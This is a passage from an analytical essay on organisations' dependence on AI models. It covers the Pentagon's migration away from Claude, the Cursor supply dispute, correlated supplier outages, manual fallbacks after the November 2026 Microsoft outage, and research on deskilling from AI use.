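*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that in early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. On 10 September, eight days after Davies's deadline, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved. He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On Monday 5 October, about a month after the deadline, the department announced that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

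The BBC had prompted that announcement by asking about reports that Claude was still widely used. In the BBC's article, reprinted by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people familiar with the matter said that the department had used Claude as recently as the week before, including for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Multiple sources also described Claude as embedded in Maven, the system that Michael had said months earlier was free of it.

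These accounts are hard to reconcile. Michael had an obvious reason to report success. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, many anonymous, and some may have been describing Maven as they last saw it. One had watched a demonstration earlier in the year. Maven has many functions, so Palantir could have moved the main ones and left Claude running in smaller ones. Kahn told the BBC that Claude would have been difficult to remove from Maven quickly, and she saw the time the department needed as a sign that such tools are not "plug and play".

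Even the October announcement may overstate what the department achieved. When asked on the television channel CNBC on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and ruled out supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses. His answer leaves open the possibility that the Pentagon used Claude for other work. The exchange appears in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a minor website, so it is weak evidence by itself.

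If the official account is roughly right, the whole migration took just over seven months, well short of the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated. He may have been too pessimistic, or officials may have shortened the reviews. Vincent calls the migration fast-tracked.

Opinions of the replacements also changed. In March, a contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave different answers to the same question. By September, Michael said that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Michael was defending his own policy, but all the suppliers had released new models in the meantime, so both judgements could have been correct at the time.

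Another official told Vincent that tasks taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal subscription to Claude. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, because it offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. By this account, the lack of these features slowed work far more than any difference between the models would.

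### A migration with the old system still running

The Pentagon had unusual advantages because it was rich and other capable suppliers were available. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that Google, xAI and OpenAI had each won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, as did Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. A small hospital whose supplier closes has no such contracts and may have no staff who could connect a new model to the patient records.

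The department also kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements. If Claude had disappeared on the day of Hegseth's order, migration would have taken far longer than any outage the department could plausibly tolerate, since few military functions could stop for seven months. Because the old and new systems overlapped, most of the work never had to stop. A long overlap is probably the easiest way to limit the damage from a withdrawal, but it works only if the old system is safe enough to leave running. In the Fable 5 case, the government thought the model was too dangerous for that.

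According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority on the Washington court wrote of the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version of Claude for government customers, after deploying it. The majority still thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

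The Pentagon replaced one AI model with several, and one of Vincent's officials now refuses to look at a team's work unless the team has run it through AI at least once. The case therefore provides a good deal of evidence about migration, but almost none about whether the military could manage without such models. The only evidence of a fallback is the return to Excel, which involved a few tasks, a few weeks after the order, among people who could still remember the old way of working.

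Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in Iran, with AI doing in hours what used to take analysts days. If so, analysts working without AI would have processed far fewer. The military's use of AI would count as dependence only if it needed to process close to a thousand targets a day to avoid serious harm, and Montgomery's figure can't show whether it did.

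### The Cursor cut-off

A private customer usually gets whatever overlap between the old system and the new one its contract provides. Cursor, a popular programming tool, lets users choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 for $60 billion. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms because other Elon Musk companies had broken them. The contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models during that period.

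The users had done nothing to cause this, and Cursor's managers apparently hadn't expected it. Co-founder Michael Truell said they had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models*, 2026).

Still, most users would have been only slightly affected. Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5%, and other models remained available. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Programmers who wanted to keep OpenAI's models could pay OpenAI directly and enter a personal access key. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), the key would have worked for chat and ordinary agents, but not for autocompletion, cloud agents, or automations.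 Someone who mainly asked questions could have switched in minutes, but a team with dozens of automations would have had to rebuild them on another model.

OpenAI did not cut anyone off. On 12 November, the deadline, it extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement with stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, will offer OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including its most capable models.

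Users who ignored the warning therefore avoided an unnecessary move, while the Pentagon staff who had bet on a settlement lost that bet. Neither group could have known the outcome in advance. Since the cut-off that users were warned about never happened, nobody found out how many teams would have been ready for it. The market may also be making it harder to switch models. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market-research firm IDC, predicts closer integration between models and the tools that run them. A customer who leaves a supplier's model would then have to leave its tool as well.

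### Why two suppliers are not two independent fallbacks

Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, whatever one thinks of the dispute with Anthropic, and he wanted several suppliers instead. That is sensible, but it protects a customer less than it seems to, because suppliers share parts that can fail.

Suppose a hospital has contracts with two AI suppliers, and each one's service is down 1% of the time, or 87.6 hours a year. If the failures are independent, meaning that an outage at one doesn't change the chance of an outage at the other, the second service is down for 1% of the time the first is down. The hospital then has neither service for about 53 minutes a year.

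Now suppose that a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from causes that stop both. Those causes alone leave the hospital without a model for 8.8 hours a year. The other nine tenths still overlap by chance, which adds 0.7 hours, so the total is about 9.5 hours, nearly eleven times as much as before. With $p$ for the share of time that each supplier is down and $s$ for the part of that downtime they have in common, the share of time without either is roughly

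$$J \approx sp + \big((1-s)\,p\big)^2.$$

When $p$ is small, the first term dominates unless $s$ is tiny. A third supplier hardly helps if the common causes stop all three suppliers, because the 8.8 hours remain. If all failures were independent, it would cut the joint outage to about 32 seconds a year. The hospital would do better to spend the money on finding a supplier that doesn't share the common causes. The length of each failure also matters, because a single nine-hour failure would exceed the emergency department's four-hour limit, while fifty short failures totaling nine hours would not.

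Nobody outside the suppliers can easily estimate $s$, but some of the shared parts are public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic relied on Amazon's cloud and chips and also used Google's. OpenAI ran mostly on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud but had begun to rent Google's chips, which Google also used for its own models. A customer who had contracts with all three therefore still depended to some degree on Google for each. A fault at Google would not necessarily have stopped all three, since Anthropic and OpenAI also had computers elsewhere. These arrangements change quickly, and even rivals make them. According to Clubic, which cites TechCrunch, Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. A failure there could affect both Claude and its rival Grok.

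OpenAI and xAI both relied on Nvidia. A shortage of Nvidia's chips would leave their existing models running but limit how many new customers they could take on. That limit matters if one large supplier fails, because its customers will turn to the others within minutes, and a rival that is working normally may have no room for them. The rival would then be ready in time but unable to carry the minimum load, which the condition for a bearable loss also requires. Contracts that reserve capacity would help, but keeping computers idle for most of the year is expensive.

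Other shared parts are closer to the customer. Maven can offer three models, but an analyst who reaches them only through Maven loses all three if it breaks. Likewise, a hospital that has contracts with several AI providers loses access to all of them if its only internet connection fails.

The law can cut a whole industry off from an AI supplier in a day. After the appeals court's ruling, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned that federal contractors and subcontractors that rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption to their operations. Even if a contractor had a second model, several of its subcontractors could lose access to the model they use. If a whole class of models were banned, customers would have no rival to move to. A customer that changes suppliers can also run into the same dispute over terms. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted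 use, but after criticism from its staff and the public, it added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

The models themselves may share flaws. According to Engadget, Musk has admitted under oath that xAI trained its models on answers from OpenAI's. Customers who left an OpenAI model because of an error might therefore find the same error in xAI's Grok, and comparing the two models' answers beforehand might not reveal it.

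## Working without the system during an outage

When every AI model that a hospital can reach fails at once, its staff have to do the work themselves until one comes back. The wait may be short. The overlapping failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in early September 2026 lasted two to three hours, by ITPro's account, and the emergency department in the earlier example could tolerate four. An outage of several days is harder to manage, partly because staff still have a backlog to clear when the system returns.

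### How a backlog grows and shrinks

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day and uses an AI system to assess them. When the system fails, staff can assess only 200 claims a day by hand. The queue grows by 800 a day, so after five days it holds 4,000 claims. Once the system is back, the office can process 1,200 claims a day, but 1,000 of those are new. That leaves room for 200 old claims a day, so clearing the queue takes another 20 days, and the five-day outage disrupts the office for 25 days in total.

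With $a$ for the cases that arrive each day, $c$ for what the fallback can handle, $r$ for the capacity after the restart and $L$ for the length of the outage in days, the time needed to clear the backlog is

$$D = \frac{(a-c)\,L}{r-a}.$$

The time needed to clear the queue depends heavily on the spare capacity after the restart, $r-a$. If the office could process 1,400 claims a day, it would clear the queue in 10 days. At 1,050 it would need 80 days, and at 1,000 it would never catch up. Doubling the manual capacity to 400 claims a day, which might mean doubling the trained staff, would only cut the time from 20 days to 15. An office that normally runs its system close to full capacity therefore recovers slowly from an outage.

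AI may help clear the backlog after an outage, since a hosted model can often take on several times its usual work for a few days if the customer pays for it. The speed would then depend on how quickly people can check the results. But the supplier's other customers will be clearing their own backlogs in the same week, so extra capacity may be scarce.

Late detection also adds to the backlog. If the system got claims wrong for a whole day before anyone noticed, the office would have to redo 1,000 of them, and the clearing time would rise from 20 days to 25. If staff noticed at once but spent the first day looking for the old forms and passwords, they would fall only 200 claims further behind and need one extra day to clear the backlog. For this office, checking the system's output every morning would therefore save more time than switching to manual work faster.

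The harm the queue does depends on who is waiting in it. If staff take claims in order of arrival, the longest wait is four days, which most claimants could probably stand. Staff can protect the others by sorting the claims and assessing urgent ones first. If 150 of each day's claims are urgent, staff can assess all of those on the day they arrive, and the longest wait for anyone else rises only to about 4.7 days. If 300 a day are urgent, 500 urgent claims will still be waiting when the system returns. Somebody also has to do the sorting, which in the emergency department was the AI system's job.

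### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

The least reliable number in the example is the 200 claims a day that staff can assess by hand, because most organisations would take it from a plan. Shelby explains how such a plan can go wrong in a financial firm. One set of rules, which includes the EU's AI Act, covers whether the firm's AI systems are safe, fair and well documented. Another covers whether an important service can continue when something it relies on fails. Different teams usually handle the two sets and seldom share a register, so a firm can approve a system as accurate and fair before anyone has worked out what to do when it stops.

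Many firms name human oversight as their fallback for an outage, but Shelby counts it only if competent staff still practise the work. If a firm has closed the manual process or let it decay, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the system as having none, even if the firm's register lists one.

The paper sorts AI systems into four tiers, according to how critical each one is to a service and how easily the firm could do without it. Tier 1 holds critical systems with no viable fallback. The board should know about each one, and the firm should plan for its loss and try to build an alternative. Tier 2 holds critical systems that have a fallback or substitute, and the firm should regularly rehearse using it. Tier 3 holds less critical systems with no fallback, where the main danger is that people start using them for more important work. Tier 4 systems are less critical and easy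 to replace, so they need little beyond ordinary monitoring.

Shelby offers a framework but no data on how many fallbacks are fictional. The paper cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in November 2024, in which about three quarters of British financial firms were using AI, but the survey figure measures use, not fallbacks. The central claim is close to true by definition, since a fallback that nobody can operate isn't a fallback. How often firms rely on such fallbacks remains an open empirical question.

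An IT failure in July 2024 illustrates how a fallback plan can fall short. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and British family doctors lost access to EMIS, the software that 58% of practices used for notes, appointments and prescriptions. The National Health Service (NHS) had a long-standing plan to use paper records and handwritten prescriptions, but many practices still had to turn patients away, according to Computer Weekly's *Global Microsoft outage hits NHS GP IT system*. Doctors could still examine patients, but they didn't have the patients' notes unless somebody had printed them beforehand.

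Rehearsing a fallback has its own risks. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026), an opinion piece by a former Pentagon official, lists a disaster-recovery test among the causes of a run of American outages in November 2026. Managers could reasonably worry about causing the failure they are preparing for. But a failure during a test at least happens when engineers are present and expecting trouble.

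### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

The largest failure in that run gave many organisations unplanned practice at working without their usual tools. On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft 365, which provides email, calendars, meetings and shared documents, failed in more than 70 countries. The outage lasted just under 24 hours according to Microsoft's incident report, as cited in Hardy's *Did AI break the internet this month?* (2026). CafeF's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* (2026) instead reports 18 hours of severe disruption and 38 hours before everything worked again.

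In England, an NHS spokesperson told AFP that the service had gone back to "other IT systems or paper records" (*England's health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*, Arab News). The GMB union said that emergency call handlers could not refer patients' details in the normal way and that a massive backlog was building, though call-outs to life-threatening emergencies seemed unaffected. Pharmacists had trouble reaching doctors' offices, which delayed some prescriptions. In Toronto, two hospital networks said that losing email had not affected patient care, and a third hospital stayed open (*Toronto hospitals and services recover email access after global Microsoft 365 outage*, The Canadian Press, 2026). These are early statements from organisations with reasons to reassure or to complain, and nobody seems to have published a count of patients harmed or delayed.

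Most of the hospitals could fall back on the telephone. Some Japanese companies apparently returned to the fax machine, and some office workers in Australia and Britain gave up and went to the pub, according to Engadget's *Microsoft services are returning after an outage took down Outlook*. Stopping work is a good response to an outage if the work can wait.

A few organisations discovered that other services depended on email. Worcestershire County Council's online portals for adult and children's social care were still running, but users could not log in because the system confirms each login by email. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026) reports that the council asked people with urgent referrals to telephone instead. A list of the council's critical systems could easily have included the portals but omitted the email service needed to log in to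 them.

Estimates of the financial damage vary widely. Mario de Cicco, an analyst at the rating firm Morningstar DBRS, put the insured losses at $300 million to $500 million, according to Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones por la caída* (2026). CafeF reports that CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, expected less than $100 million, and its competitor Kovrr gave an upper estimate of $700 million. The total damage to the world economy could reach several billion dollars, according to finanzen.at's *Microsoft-Ausfall und die Folgen* (2026), but that is a rough guess.

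Insured losses are a poor measure of harm. Many policies cover only malicious attacks, and those that cover technical faults often start paying only after four hours for a small firm and 12 hours or more for a large one. CyberCube gave these gaps in cover as one reason for its low figure. It also gave reasons more relevant to fallback, noting that firms had quickly moved to other channels and had lost no data. Andrea DeField, a lawyer quoted by Infobae, asked whether companies had lost revenue or only delayed it. A shop that sells through promotional emails may have lost a day's sales for good. An accountant who missed a filing deadline has only one filing to catch up on but could still face a claim from the client.

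### Restarting, and repairing the tools of repair

According to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, the outage began with a defect that Microsoft had introduced in July in the servers that connect users to its services. The defect caused no harm for more than three months. On 12 November, the servers were carrying extra traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service, and some of them stopped responding. Microsoft's systems automatically sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed in turn, and within two hours more than 80% were unresponsive.

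Restarting the servers didn't work at first, because each one that came back received all the waiting requests and failed again. In terms of the benefits office example, Microsoft was reopening with capacity well below the number of new cases, so the queue could only grow. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that engineers eventually took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the correction and restarted it again before letting traffic back in, working through the servers in groups. Microsoft also doubled the time its email system keeps trying to deliver a message, from 24 hours to 48, and later found no business messages permanently lost. In Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026), the security consultant Rayad Kamal Ayub concludes that a machine may restart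 successfully and still be unable to handle normal demand. A recovery drill that leaves out the waiting traffic would not reveal this problem.

The usual repair tools were not much use either. Microsoft's automated recovery could not handle a failure on this scale, and its normal method of undoing a recent change was not a quick fix for a change made months earlier. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reports that some pages of the site where customers' technicians manage their accounts would not load. Some users could not even open Microsoft's status page, according to IBTimes UK's *Office Workers Cut Off From Email and Chat as Microsoft Teams Falters*.

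TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* describes an earlier Microsoft failure, in which a defect in the system that distributes updates sent an untested update to every customer at once. Within minutes, Microsoft tried to reverse the update automatically, but the same defect had corrupted the data needed to do so. Engineers had to reverse it by hand, which took much longer.

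Manual work also ended the failure at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025. An automated system had left an essential address record empty and did not repair it, so customers' programs could no longer find one of Amazon's main databases. According to Ali's *Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage*, Amazon's engineers had to switch off the automation and intervene themselves. They reported the original fault fixed at 8:35 am, but outages rose again around 1 pm, and the service was not back to normal until 6:53 pm, ten hours after the repair. The manual fallback worked because Amazon still had people who understood the system well enough to run it without its automation.

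An AI supplier could get into the same difficulty if its engineers use its own model to read error logs and write fixes. When the model fails, they lose their best tool for repairing it. They could use a rival's model if it is still running and they have already arranged access. Otherwise they need colleagues who can find the fault without a model. Power companies have long faced a similar problem. Most large power stations need outside electricity to start up, so grid operators arrange for a few stations that can start by themselves.

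### What happens when people lose the AI itself

Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI had caused the November outage. The outage is weak evidence about dependence on AI because people lost Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, at the same time as their email, and nobody can tell how much of the disruption came from losing each. Email is also easier to replace than some AI systems. Almost anyone can make a telephone call instead, but replacing a system that assesses benefit claims takes people who know how to assess them.

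The outage shows that a fault in ordinary software can make an AI system useless. Copilot had trouble reaching users' emails, calendars and files. So did rival products, and OpenAI and Anthropic both reported problems with the connectors that link their models to Microsoft's services. An employee who switched from Copilot to Claude to get through their email might have found that the model worked but still couldn't reach their inbox.

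Better evidence comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and OpenAI restored access about four weeks later. Programmers elsewhere in Europe kept the tool, so researchers could compare them with programmers in Italy. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to follow more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban began and four after.

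Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the amount or quality of the Italians' output, but they resolved fewer reported problems. On an average day about 1.4% of users resolved one, and the ban cut that by nearly half a percentage point. Less experienced programmers became more productive, and in the first two working days they were about 10% more likely to produce something. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers without their realising it, or that it had been distracting them. The first explanation was plausible in 2023, when another study found that ChatGPT got 52% of a set of programming questions wrong. Current models are much better at programming, so beginners who lost access to one today would be less likely to benefit.

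An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), found that output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure came from a smaller sample of about 8,000 professional users and counted only software releases, which are rare. The 2024 paper replaces it, and the 50% figure should not be used as an estimate of dependence.

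Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over a longer period, from eight weeks before it to four weeks after it ended. They compared Italian programmers with French and Portuguese ones, 88,022 people in total, and counted new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to merge changes. By this measure, losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%. The Italians also took up new programming languages less often. Beginners lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

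The two studies may disagree because they measured different things over different periods. Four days before Easter is a short time in a software project, so the longer study is probably the better guide to the effects of a lasting loss. Neither study measured a complete loss of AI, because Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and many seem to have bypassed the ban with software that hid their location. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they had made little difference.

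If the benefits office's output fell by 6.4%, staff could still assess 936 of the 1,000 claims a day. A five-day outage would leave a backlog of 320 claims, which the office would clear in less than two days. But the programmers affected by the Italian ban had been using ChatGPT to help with work they already knew how to do, and it had been public for only four months. We can't infer from their experience what would happen to an office whose AI system does most of the assessing.

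Programmers have also started using AI much more since then. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites an estimate that by the end of 2024, American programmers wrote about 30% of their functions (self-contained pieces of code) with AI's help. The same research associates AI with only 2.4% more output, measured in saved changes to code. So even if programmers use AI heavily, their output would not necessarily collapse without it, at least while they can still write the code themselves.

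Researchers do not yet seem to have studied outages of chatbots or coding assistants in the same way. The September failures would be an interesting first case, because they affected three rival services at overlapping times and left users with fewer alternatives than the Italians had. But a programmer can fill two or three hours with meetings and postponed chores, so even a careful study might find very little effect.

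## How unused skills decay and whether they return

The Italian programmers could carry on without ChatGPT because they had learned to program before it existed. A fallback that relies on people lasts only as long as they keep their skills or teach them to newcomers. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill that somebody once had. In principle, the remedy is simply to start practising again. Someone who has worked with an AI system from the beginning may never have learned the skill, and would then need a teacher.

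Deskilling is hard to measure because a fall in unaided performance can have other causes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes comparing the decisions people make after losing an algorithm's help with those they would have made if they had never had it. Worse decisions mean the help has deskilled them, and better ones mean they have learned from it. Nobody can observe the same person in both conditions, so a study needs a comparison group, ideally one chosen at random. Experiments on students and volunteers usually have such a group, but studies of experienced professionals, who matter more for a fallback today, mostly lack one.

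### People who are still learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised it, and then they took a test without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms to practise with textbooks and notes, with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version of that chatbot that gave hints.

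Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with textbooks, but 17% worse on the test. The tutoring version raised practice results by 127%, but KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that without the tutor, its users did only about as well on the test as the textbook group.

This is good evidence that the ordinary chatbot hindered learning, but it provides little evidence about forgetting, because the students were tested immediately after practising, on material they were still learning. The experiment also took place at a single school, excluded honours classes, and did not follow the students for long enough to show whether the gap lasted.

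Other experiments suggest that the effect on skill depends heavily on how people use the assistant. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) found no effect of access to a language model on overall learning in two laboratory experiments. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked a simulated assistant for help more often when asking cost less. Those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone, but the amount of reasoning they had done themselves predicted their later skill better than the number of requests did. However, people chose how often to ask, and weaker players may have asked more. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), assistants that withhold answers have prevented skill loss in earlier studies but have not yet made people better than those who had no AI.

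The largest of the recent experiments, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), covers 1,222 people who did arithmetic or reading comprehension. After only 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost it did worse than those who had never had it, and gave up more often. Adults can't forget arithmetic that quickly, so it's more likely that they had got used to quick answers and were less willing to struggle, or that the others had warmed up by doing the problems themselves. Either effect might wear off in an afternoon. If so, it would cause some trouble at the start of an outage but wouldn't threaten a fallback that has to last for months.

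The evidence for programmers is thinner. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with an AI assistant understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the assistant passively, and they were not significantly more efficient. The sample was small and included only beginners. But debugging is the skill a firm would need most if the assistant that wrote its code were withdrawn.

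### Experienced doctors and pilots

The most discussed evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

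The study followed 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months or so before the AI system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

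Once the AI system was in place, procedures were randomly assigned to use it or not, but every doctor had been exposed to it. The study can therefore only compare the periods before and after AI was introduced, which also differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. This can't be checked because the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the searching happens. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if some of their early success had been luck.

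The results with AI are also odd. The doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of those procedures, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. A meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite puts the usual benefit of such systems at 8.1 percentage points. If neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas, the system helped little in practice, or the doctors had become less attentive whether or not they were using AI.

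*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the secondary results did not decline significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is fair for advanced adenomas, which stayed at about 0.06 per procedure. It is less convincing for total adenomas, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43 per procedure, a decline that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it. One of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), offered a different interpretation of the fall. Doctors who can rely on a machine to spot growths may practise spotting less and focus on other parts of the job, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. This may make them better doctors as long as the machine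 works. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that the change becomes unsafe only when the hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need without AI.

Two later studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and the adjusted difference between the first and last figures was not significant.

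The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that the study found no decline in doctors' performance without AI, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study took place at a single centre, and the research team included developers of the AI system.

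The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and all the doctors had gained experience by then, which could hide a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

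Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result and the Polish one can both be right. They tested doctors after the AI had been permanently withdrawn, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A doctor who expects AI help tomorrow may look less carefully today, and recover once the help is gone. If so, doctors keep their skill but are less attentive while they expect help, which would be mostly good news for relying on them as a fallback. The Polish situation is still closer to a sudden outage, in which people who have been using AI all week have to work without it.

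The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for research on doctors' reasoning and found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Its 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and all had trained long before such systems existed. No study of such doctors can show how well those who train with AI from the start will manage without it.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that Casner and Schooler found that 38% of airline pilots failed basic simulator tasks that required them to keep track of their situation, while the pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well. This makes sense if people keep the skills they still use and lose the ones the autopilot has taken over entirely.

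The evidence on hand-flying is inconsistent, however. Park and colleagues also cite a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann for the claim that motor skills last, but its title says that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills", and Budzyń and colleagues cite it as evidence that pilots' manual skills had diminished. A single test also can't show how the same pilots would have done twenty years earlier. They must have mastered the tasks to qualify, but they could have lost the skill since then through age, long gaps between training sessions or for other reasons.

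### A model of skill and delegation

None of these studies lasted long enough to show what happens when a whole profession hands over its work for decades. Park and colleagues, three electrical engineers in South Korea, tried to work this out with a mathematical model. In it, $H$ is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence. $D$ is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and $K$ is the AI's ability on the same scale as $H$. Skill changes over time according to

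$$\frac{dH}{dt} = a(H+e)(1-H)(1-D) - bHD.$$

The first part of the equation describes learning, and $a$ sets its pace. The factor $1-D$ is included because people learn only from the work they do themselves, and $1-H$ because they improve more slowly as they approach mastery. The factor $H+e$ means that people who already have some skill learn faster than complete beginners. The small number $e$, usually 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning. The second part describes forgetting, and $b$ sets its pace. Forgetting increases with how much skill people have and with the share of tasks they no longer do.

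In most of their simulations, Park and colleagues set $a$ at 0.05 and $b$ at 0.03. With those values, someone with a skill of 0.8 stays at that level if they delegate about a quarter of the work. If they delegate half, they forget about three times as fast as they learn.

The second equation describes how much people delegate:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\big[g(K-H) + qD\big].$$

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and $g$ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. They also copy one another, with strength $q$. The factor $D(1-D)$ keeps delegation between 0 and 1. The equations are coupled because people who delegate become less skilled, which widens the gap and leads them to delegate more.

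The system has two stable states. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing, and small disturbances die away as long as $K$ is below 1. In the other, people have no skill and delegate everything, and this state is stable however good or bad the AI is. A society's starting point determines which state it reaches, because people on the wrong side of the dividing line between the two slide towards dependence.

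Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with some random variation over 200 time steps to see where a realistic population would end up, and repeated this 50 times for each value of $K$. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when $K$ was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when $K$ was 0.85, at 0.16 when $K$ was 0.90, and at 0.05 when $K$ was 0.95. They call 0.85 a critical threshold, beyond which a small improvement in AI causes human skill to collapse.

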